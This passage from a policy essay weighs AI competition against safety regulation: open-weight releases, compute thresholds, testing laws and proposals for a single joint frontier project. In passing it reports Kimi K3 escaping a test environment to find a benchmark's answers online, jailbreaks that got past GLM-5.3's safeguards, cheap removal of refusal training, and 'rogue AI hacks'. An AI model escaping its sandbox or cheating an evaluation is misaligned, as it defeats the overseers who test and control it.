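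Five labs could still restrain one another if they were independent, a check that a single lab would lack. Google competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind, but it is also an investor in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google put about $10 billion into Anthropic when it went public, and that Anthropic can ask Google for another $10 billion in financing. Lichtenberg lists Google among the holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights, so the investment gives it little formal control. But it does give Google a reason to want Anthropic to do well, and perhaps to keep quiet about Anthropic's failures.

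## Restrictions on open weights

Labs that invest in one another may be slow to expose one another's failures. Open-weight models provide a different check on those labs, so antimonopolists have good reason to oppose limits on open release. Safety advocates mostly want limits on the most capable models, since small models for tasks such as translation pose little danger.

### Why release is hard to undo

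The developer of a closed model can block misuse. Anthropic, for example, screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts (*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates*, 2026). Developers can't screen requests to a model that people download and run themselves. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

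Some developers do little to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

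Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

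Developers can't recall weights after an accident either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as observing that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. But a month is a short time, and attackers rarely announce which tools they used. The House committee points to South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in early autumn 2026, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

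### What open models do for competition

A start-up that can download a strong model doesn't have to raise the money to train one. Perault notes that Lina Khan, as FTC chair, recognised this benefit in 2024, and so did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications. The NTIA recommended that the government monitor open weights for risks but not restrict them for the time being.

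Open models also put pressure on prices. Once a developer publishes weights without a restrictive licence, any cloud company can offer the same model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, cost half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). But it cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. It also produced 150 million tokens in tests by the rating firm Artificial Analysis, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, which uses up some of the saving over Claude Opus 5.5.

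The pressure is weakest on the newest abilities, where the newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

Open weights let outside researchers study a model's weights directly and keep a copy that the developer can't quietly weaken. A discount on a closed model would give them neither benefit. Anthropic, for example, briefly and quietly weakened Fable 5 for people working on rival models.

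Open weights give customers some independence from suppliers. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore can't raise the price of the models Airbnb already has or switch them off.

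### How far open models are behind

Both the competition case and the safety case depend on how close open models are to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model is released.

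Others measure the gap by hacking ability alone. Epoch AI does so, as does Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the test measured | Open models | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
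| General ability | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability | Best open models since January | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | mid-2026 | AISI |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private figure may be more accurate. However, Willison cites an index on which K3.1 Pro scored higher in October than every closed model except Opus 5.5.

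Averages can also hide a difference on the hardest tasks. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on one hacking benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But in 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20.

When an open-weight model soon matches a closed one, competition improves because closed labs have less time to charge high prices, but defenders also have less time to repair software before everyone can attack it. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with broadly similar hacking ability, came out in August. If it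 had come out in May, customers would have had a cheap alternative three months sooner, but defenders would have had three months less to make repairs.

### Whether openness spreads power or only use

In 2023 the researchers David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that open AI does little to spread power. Even the most open systems leave the computing power, data and skilled labour with a few large companies, and some of those companies use the language of openness to resist regulation. This antimonopoly objection to open weights doesn't depend on fear of catastrophe.

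Kimi K3 illustrates much of the argument. Moonshot published the weights, code and training infrastructure but not the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. Running it is also expensive. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. Most users therefore have to rent servers, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so open weights can free them from the model's developer but leave them dependent on a cloud company.

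Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. But people who run these models still rely on someone else to train each new one. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, doubt that private markets will fund many open frontier models, because training is expensive and the return is uncertain. The House committee says the leading Chinese developers lose heavily on their open models and rely on state support.

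Those sponsors can change their minds. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The House committee says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If Beijing did so, Airbnb could keep its current version of Qwen but might not get the next one.

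Widder, West and Whittaker are therefore right about who decides what to build. Their argument about power over customers is weaker, because a company that can leave its supplier has bargaining power even if it could never train a model. Open weights also make it harder for a small group to keep a powerful ability to itself for long. Someone who planned to use exclusive access to the best AI for a coup would have a lead of months instead of years, although a few months might be enough.

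### American policy since 2024

The federal government has continued to allow open release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets officials examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House told companies in August it would exempt open models from this voluntary review. According to the news agency Xinhua, the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might review open models later if their abilities increased sharply. In October the White House had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it would cover. Conner (2026) discusses the gaps in *The Many Open Questions*.

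The exemption makes little sense as safety policy, because the government would review models that a developer could still withdraw but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. It makes more sense as competition policy, because the review would probably burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not their open rivals, which is the opposite of what critics of regulatory capture predicted.

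Congress has worried more about where open models come from. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because these were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model matched their combination of price and performance.

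The chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying despite security warnings until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be even harder to remove, because a company can rename it and build it into other products. The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (covered in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

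The chairmen don't want to leave the market to closed labs. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announces the findings, they ask whether American strategy does enough to spare companies a choice between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones. But if the government barred Chinese models before good American substitutes existed, the best open alternative would be Ergo, which is about twice as far behind as Kimi, and many customers would presumably buy from Anthropic or OpenAI.

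An American ban on releasing open weights would also help the closed labs. It would stop Amazon from publishing its weights but would not stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot. It would therefore do little to keep strong models from criminals, and it would leave fewer alternatives to the Chinese models.

### Marginal risk and the Kimi test

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause without it. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year with existing tools and would carry out 1,050 with a new open model. The marginal risk is 50 attacks a year, even if the model's laboratory results look alarming. If defenders could use the same model to prevent 80 attacks a year, releasing it would reduce the total to 970.

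Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro on these grounds. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Part of the increase came from security material mixed into its general training data, and part from security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

It then tested the filter's effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3%. The filter therefore removed about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

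The cuts look small, but marginal risk depends on what else is available. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models and said it was behind some that had been public for at least three months. That baseline is too generous, because closed models' developers can block a criminal's requests, so other open models are a better one. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, about five points below the unfiltered Kimi and about five points above the released version. On this single in-house test, the filter kept the release from raising the level of freely available hacking ability.

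Kimi also remained competitive after filtering, scoring 65.7% on a coding test where Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Customers who want a cheaper coding model lose little, but defenders looking for flaws in old software lose some of the same ability as attackers. Moonshot's figures don't show how easily someone could train the missing skills back in.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can still allow the best open models to improve quickly. If every developer only has to stay slightly below the best open model, no single release adds much. On Moonshot's test, the scores of freely available models rose from K3's 33.3% to more than 80% within months. A regulator who approved each step might never have approved the total increase.

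### Options between release and a ban

A delay is the simplest compromise. Suppose developers could publish weights only six months after a closed model first reached the same general ability. On Raschka's dates, Amazon would have had to withhold Ergo's weights for about another week, and Moonshot would have had to withhold K3.1 Pro's until March 2027. Moonshot would have remained a competitor, because it could still have sold access through its own servers, as it did for 12 days before publishing the weights, but customers couldn't have run the model themselves until then. A delay works best for dangers that defenders can fix in the meantime, such as software flaws. It helps much less with biological weapons, because defenders can't fix people's vulnerability to them the way they can fix software.

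A capability threshold would instead forbid open release above a certain level of danger. A limit of 50% on Moonshot's hacking test, for example, would allow K3 but forbid K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash. Enforcing a threshold would require better measurement than testers have now. NIST, the US standards agency, had to base its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If hacking ability keeps rising with general training, every competitive model will eventually exceed a fixed threshold, and a rule aimed at a few dangerous releases will become a ban on open models near the frontier. Better filtering could postpone that, but Moonshot's first attempt removed only 9.5 points.

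Vetted access keeps the weights private and lets approved people use the model. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak both worked this way. This gives defenders a head start but does not help start-ups that aren't on the approved list. It also gives power to whoever writes the list. The labs chose the members at first, but *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration had begun to decide who could use the newest models.

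Asawa and Gonzalez develop a more cautious version of Konwinski's public research commons in their June 2026 essay. They think the AI community has polarised around a false choice between leaving frontier models with a few labs for the sake of safety and releasing powerful models without adequate oversight. They think each side has legitimate worries but that both outcomes would be bad.

As an alternative, Asawa and Gonzalez propose nonprofit institutions with permanent backing from governments, companies and philanthropists. The institutions would train researchers, advise policymakers and work at the frontier, but they wouldn't have to publish every model's weights. Trusted researchers could examine the inner workings of a lab's model under secure conditions, with rules that stop the lab from choosing the researchers or what they study. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to medicine, where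 a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help judge it.

Asawa and Gonzalez are right that governments have more than two options, and their proposal would address a weakness in the safety case for restrictions, that much of the evidence comes from labs that would profit from them. But it would not remove the trade-off, because a company like Airbnb can't run its customer service on a model that only vetted researchers may inspect. The commons would spread knowledge but put less pressure on prices than open weights do. It would also be expensive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that the cost of research drove the leading labs towards commercial investors. They hope that permanent public backing would prevent a repeat, but a government that provided most of the money would have considerable influence over which researchers count as trusted.

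## Compute thresholds, testing rules and barriers to entry

Few safety laws limit how many companies may work at the frontier, but a law can still change the number by making it more expensive to reach the frontier or stay there. The effect depends on whether a rule costs every company the same amount or costs larger companies more, and on how long it delays them.

### Fixed costs, exemptions and fines

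Suppose a law requires each developer to write a safety plan, hire auditors and report accidents, at a cost of $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance. A company with $50 million would spend 10%, which could easily exceed its profit. The law would be a barrier to entry even though its requirements are the same for both companies.

Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue would spare the smaller company but impose the full cost on any company that crosses the threshold. A company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to spend $5 million on compliance, or about 1% of its revenue. If it keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, it would need another $25 million in sales to make up the loss. That is a nuisance for a company of that size but little reason to stop growing. A compliance cost of $50 million would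 be a serious obstacle.

A flat fine also hurts small companies more. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would cap fines for breaking its reporting rules at $1 million a day. At its November run rate, Anthropic takes in that much every six or seven minutes, while a company with $50 million in annual revenue takes a week. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes penalties that grow with a company's global revenue, which would cost Anthropic more than its smaller rivals.

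### Where the laws draw their lines

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. They raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

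New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise.

In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act copied the $500 million threshold in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced a month later, uses tiers instead, and only the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier.

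| Law or proposal | Training operations | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework and risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | No minimum | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports |
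| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration and fees |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, plus a licensed verifier |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in research spending | Testing, outside evaluation and possible blocking |

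Whether a threshold in the table uses "and" or "or" matters a lot to a new competitor. A lab that spends $1.5 billion a year on research but has nothing to sell yet would escape the heavier duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because it has no revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover it in full because of its spending. There is a good safety reason for this, since a model can be dangerous before it earns any money, but a well-funded lab with no product is also the kind of company most likely to challenge Anthropic.

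The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks that require another law. Such a law may follow from recommendations the governor's office announced in November 2026 for standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Taken literally, that wording would end the exemption for small companies.

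### Why start-ups still complain

Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions free them from the burden. They have some grounds for this. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, developers below the revenue line still have to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act also counts the computing power used in a model's original training run plus any later modification, so a start-up that adapts somebody else's very large open model might arguably become a frontier developer, and would need legal advice to find out. Large customers may also ask small suppliers for the documents that large suppliers publish.

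CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This gave the leading labs a further advantage, because they already had much of the paperwork that a newcomer has to produce from scratch.

Still, these laws look like a small burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. SB 53 costs little to comply with partly because legislators removed so much from it, and it did not cover one of the most serious AI incidents so far. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

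### Amodei's testing proposal

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed regulating frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside evaluators would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

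Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see the unedited version, examine the company's best models and publish its own opinion. An agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The proposal is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because the agency would mostly look for violations in these reports instead of approving each model in advance.

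Much of the cost of testing would be fixed, because checking whether a model can help design a virus takes the same experts whether the model earns $1 million or $1 billion. A ban on a company's newest model would also hurt a newcomer more, because Anthropic could go on selling its older models, while a company with only one model would have nothing to sell.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Other objections don't depend on Anthropic's motives, and Amodei raises one himself. He says a company that commits to a fixed list of safety requirements will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary policy, but it could rewrite that policy much more easily than a government can change a law.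 The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly favours starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and warns that AI will overload the system with new candidates. An AI testing agency could be overloaded too. Anthropic admits that there is not yet a mature industry of independent evaluators. If there are only a few qualified teams, the largest labs could book them months ahead and leave newcomers waiting. Anthropic also worries that companies will shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment might also give a new lab a fairer chance of getting a good evaluator.

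Officials could also use the power to block models for political ends. When the government forced Fable 5 offline that same month, Anthropic said applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026). Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on specified violations, possibly only through a court, and would require it to treat equally capable models equally. These limits would protect a small developer without allies in government even more than they would protect Anthropic.

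Other proposals do not include the power to block a model's release. OpenAI's proposal would not let its evaluator stop one (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would force developers to give the government access to their models, but developers would not need approval to release them or have to fix problems the testers found (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*). A start-up would have less to fear from either plan, but neither would stop a company determined to release a dangerous model.

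### Licences, export controls and caps

A licensing rule requires a company to get permission before it acts. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, since a large developer could not train or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. Filing the form would cost little, but a licence that an official could refuse or delay would cost far more. If a new lab spends $100 million a month on staff and rented chips, a three-month wait costs it $300 million, 60 times the compliance bill in the earlier example. An established lab would also lose money, but it could cover the cost of the delay with revenue from its existing models.

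Chip export controls cost American AI developers very little. Chip makers lose sales, and foreign developers have to pay more or manage with fewer and worse chips. The burden grows with the number of chips a developer needs, so it is heaviest for foreign labs trying to reach the frontier. The controls may help American start-ups by leaving more chips for sale at home.

Amodei credits export controls with much of America's lead in AI and wants to tighten them. But if the controls slowed Chinese open-model developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, they would weaken one of the main checks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, even if no American developer left the market.

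A fixed cap on training lets followers catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. The effect of a percentage cap depends on which companies must obey it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Suppose the leader has a million chips and a challenger has 100,000. If both obey the 20% limit, the leader still has ten times as many chips for this research. If only the leader has to obey it, its advantage shrinks to about three to one (200,000 chips against 66,000).

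The percentage cap would preserve the leader's advantage if it covered every developer, but erode it if it covered only those at the frontier. Safety advocates who also care about competition therefore have a reason to prefer the narrower cap, as long as challengers lose their exemption before they become as dangerous as the leader.

### Kaplan's figures

All these compute limits assume that dangerous models take a lot of computation to train. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on where those limits should be set. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Participants in a LessWrong discussion noted that this count included reinforcement learning as well as initial training,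 and one thought that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably taken more than that (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

Most new Claude models would therefore fall below the compute threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if one of its models crossed the threshold, but it would not have to file the reports these laws require for each frontier model when releasing a model below it. A newcomer with equally good methods might approach the frontier without crossing the threshold, which would help competition but defeat the threshold's purpose.

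Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as in the EU's law and Anthropic's proposal, would help for a while. If the operations needed to train a model with a given ability halved every eight months, the pace that Goldstein and Salib cite for training costs, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The FRONTIER Act is badly designed for this, because the official in charge could raise its thresholds but not lower them. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). But the legislature would have to adopt them, because it removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered.

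Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses when it works on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A company could therefore stay below a training threshold and still sell a more capable service by giving each task more computing power.

Warner's bill avoids both problems by defining frontier models by what they can do. But a developer can't know whether its model has a dangerous ability until somebody tests it, so small companies might have to pay for tests to prove that they are exempt. Revenue and spending are much easier to check, and better algorithms don't change whether a $50 billion company counts as large. But they are better measures of who can afford to comply than of whose model is dangerous, so a law probably needs to consider both a model's abilities and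 its developer's finances.

Strict compute caps are harder to enforce if a strong model needs less compute than regulators thought, because a secret project can use a smaller cluster of chips, which inspectors are less likely to find. Governments would then have to monitor smaller clusters, which would bring more companies and universities under the rules.

### Evidence from other industries

Critics of AI testing rules often cite drug regulation as a warning. Frazier argues that clinical trials and slow reviews have made "upstart drug developers" a contradiction in terms and protected established companies from competition. He overstates the case, since small biotechnology firms discover many new drugs. But they often sell the drug, or the whole company, to a larger firm that can pay for the trials. Expensive AI testing could similarly lead start-ups to build promising models and then sell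 themselves to Google or Microsoft.

Better evidence comes from cement, another industry with few firms and high fixed costs. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), the economist Stephen Ryan found that the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act significantly raised the cost of opening a new plant. He also found that established firms gained from the rules because fewer competitors entered, whereas a standard estimate of compliance costs would wrongly show them losing.

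Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had a large effect on mobile apps, a very different market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. An app can cost very little to make, so even a modest compliance bill may exceed what its developer expects to earn.

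In frontier AI, by contrast, a developer that must spend $1 billion to compete would not give up because of a $5 million reporting duty, which adds only 0.5% to its costs. Evidence from the cement industry suggests that rules that make entry itself harder are more dangerous to competition. In AI, those would be long waits for approval, expensive tests that a company must pass before it has any income, and caps that stop it from training a competitive model.

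### Public computing power

A government can lower other costs for newcomers while adding safety duties. SB 53 imposed such duties and also set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee). Frazier, who worries that high compliance costs favour established firms, wants more projects like CalCompute and New York's Empire AI, which he cites as models for giving researchers and start-ups affordable computing power. He also wants governments to open more of their data and support shared research into training and alignment methods.

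Projects on this scale are unlikely to create another frontier developer. Empire AI began with about $400 million in public and private money, and Parekh's figure for Anthropic's compute commitments is more than 2,000 times as large. Public clusters could still help universities study safety, help start-ups build specialised models, and give small developers somewhere to run legally required tests.

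Paying for the tests collectively might do more for competition. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they assess. If companies contributed in proportion to revenue, the fund would also remove most of the barrier to entry. Suppose testing costs $5 million for each of the two companies in the first example. The one with $50 billion in revenue would pay almost all of the $10 million, and the one with $50 million would pay about $10,000.

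## Proposals for a single joint frontier project

A joint frontier project is a single national or international body that would take over frontier AI development from competing companies. It would deliberately cut the number of frontier developers to one, whereas compute thresholds and testing rules may reduce the number but rarely aim to. Supporters hope a joint project would end the race between labs, and some say openly that they want a monopoly. How much power that monopoly would concentrate depends on who owns the project, who votes on its decisions, what it forbids others to do, and who may use its models.

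### A lab that joins its rival

The simplest version of a joint project needs no government. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that neared AGI first, provided the rival was safety-conscious and shared its values. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The leading lab would have gained OpenAI's help while keeping its owners, its board and its control over who used its models. Other labs could have kept racing, because the promise bound only OpenAI. OpenAI would also have had to judge a competitor's values and prospects while its own business depended on that judgment.

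OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, omit the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That could still mean pooling work with a rival, but he doesn't say what would trigger this. He also says he would much rather see power decentralised among people than see a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence. A merger of leading labs would go against that preference, so dropping the promise is consistent with his anti-monopoly language, though it also serves OpenAI's interest in winning.

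### A Manhattan Project or a CERN

A government could take over frontier development. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a desert compound where top researchers would work. The aim would be a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that other states would have to accept American terms. The government might not need to ban private labs, because it would be taking their chips.

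The main international alternative is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose member countries share equipment that few could afford alone. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would have to forbid competition because several companies can already build frontier models, whereas CERN needs no such ban because the cost of a particle collider deters others from building one. MAGIC's members would outlaw training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium, the same limit that MIRI's researchers proposed two years later. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

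MAGIC's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, but only vetted researchers would do the most advanced work. Companies could continue to make narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

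Miotti and Wasil say the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal for MAGIC doesn't explain how members would vote. If every country had one vote, India and Iceland would have equal influence, but if votes were weighted by financial contribution, the United States and China would probably run the project.

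### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has worked out the voting in much more detail. His plan is the core of *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of research notes that Forethought published in January 2026. It copies Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries built and owned the first global satellite communications network. Forethought says the model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

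In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, despite TSMC's dominance of chip production, but both it and China could invest later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and pay for much larger training runs.

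Each member's votes would be proportional to its shares. The United States would hold 52%, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which lab gets the contract, what limits to put on the AI's goals and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% in total, giving all nine 67%, just over two-thirds. If a founder with even half a percentage point disagreed, the United States would need votes from countries that joined later. The other members could not pass a major decision against the United States, because they would have only 48% combined.

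MacAskill sets aside 23% of the shares for later members and would let large companies buy some of them without voting rights. If companies bought all 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would hold about 68% of the votes (52 out of 77), enough for a major decision. Only the rule about founders would then prevent it from acting alone, and that rule appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in his draft treaty.

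Members could buy advanced chips and would share the profits. Countries that stayed out but respected the rules would get a smaller share and could buy access to the models the project chose to offer. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

In member countries, anyone outside the project would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that many operations in training, so several companies could probably stay near today's frontier without permission. The project could lower the limit as training became more efficient, and would have to do so to have a real monopoly.

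| Design | Owner | Who decides | What it bans outside | Who gets access | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping aside for a rival | The leading lab's owners | The leading lab | Nothing | Whoever the leading lab chooses | OpenAI, 2018 |
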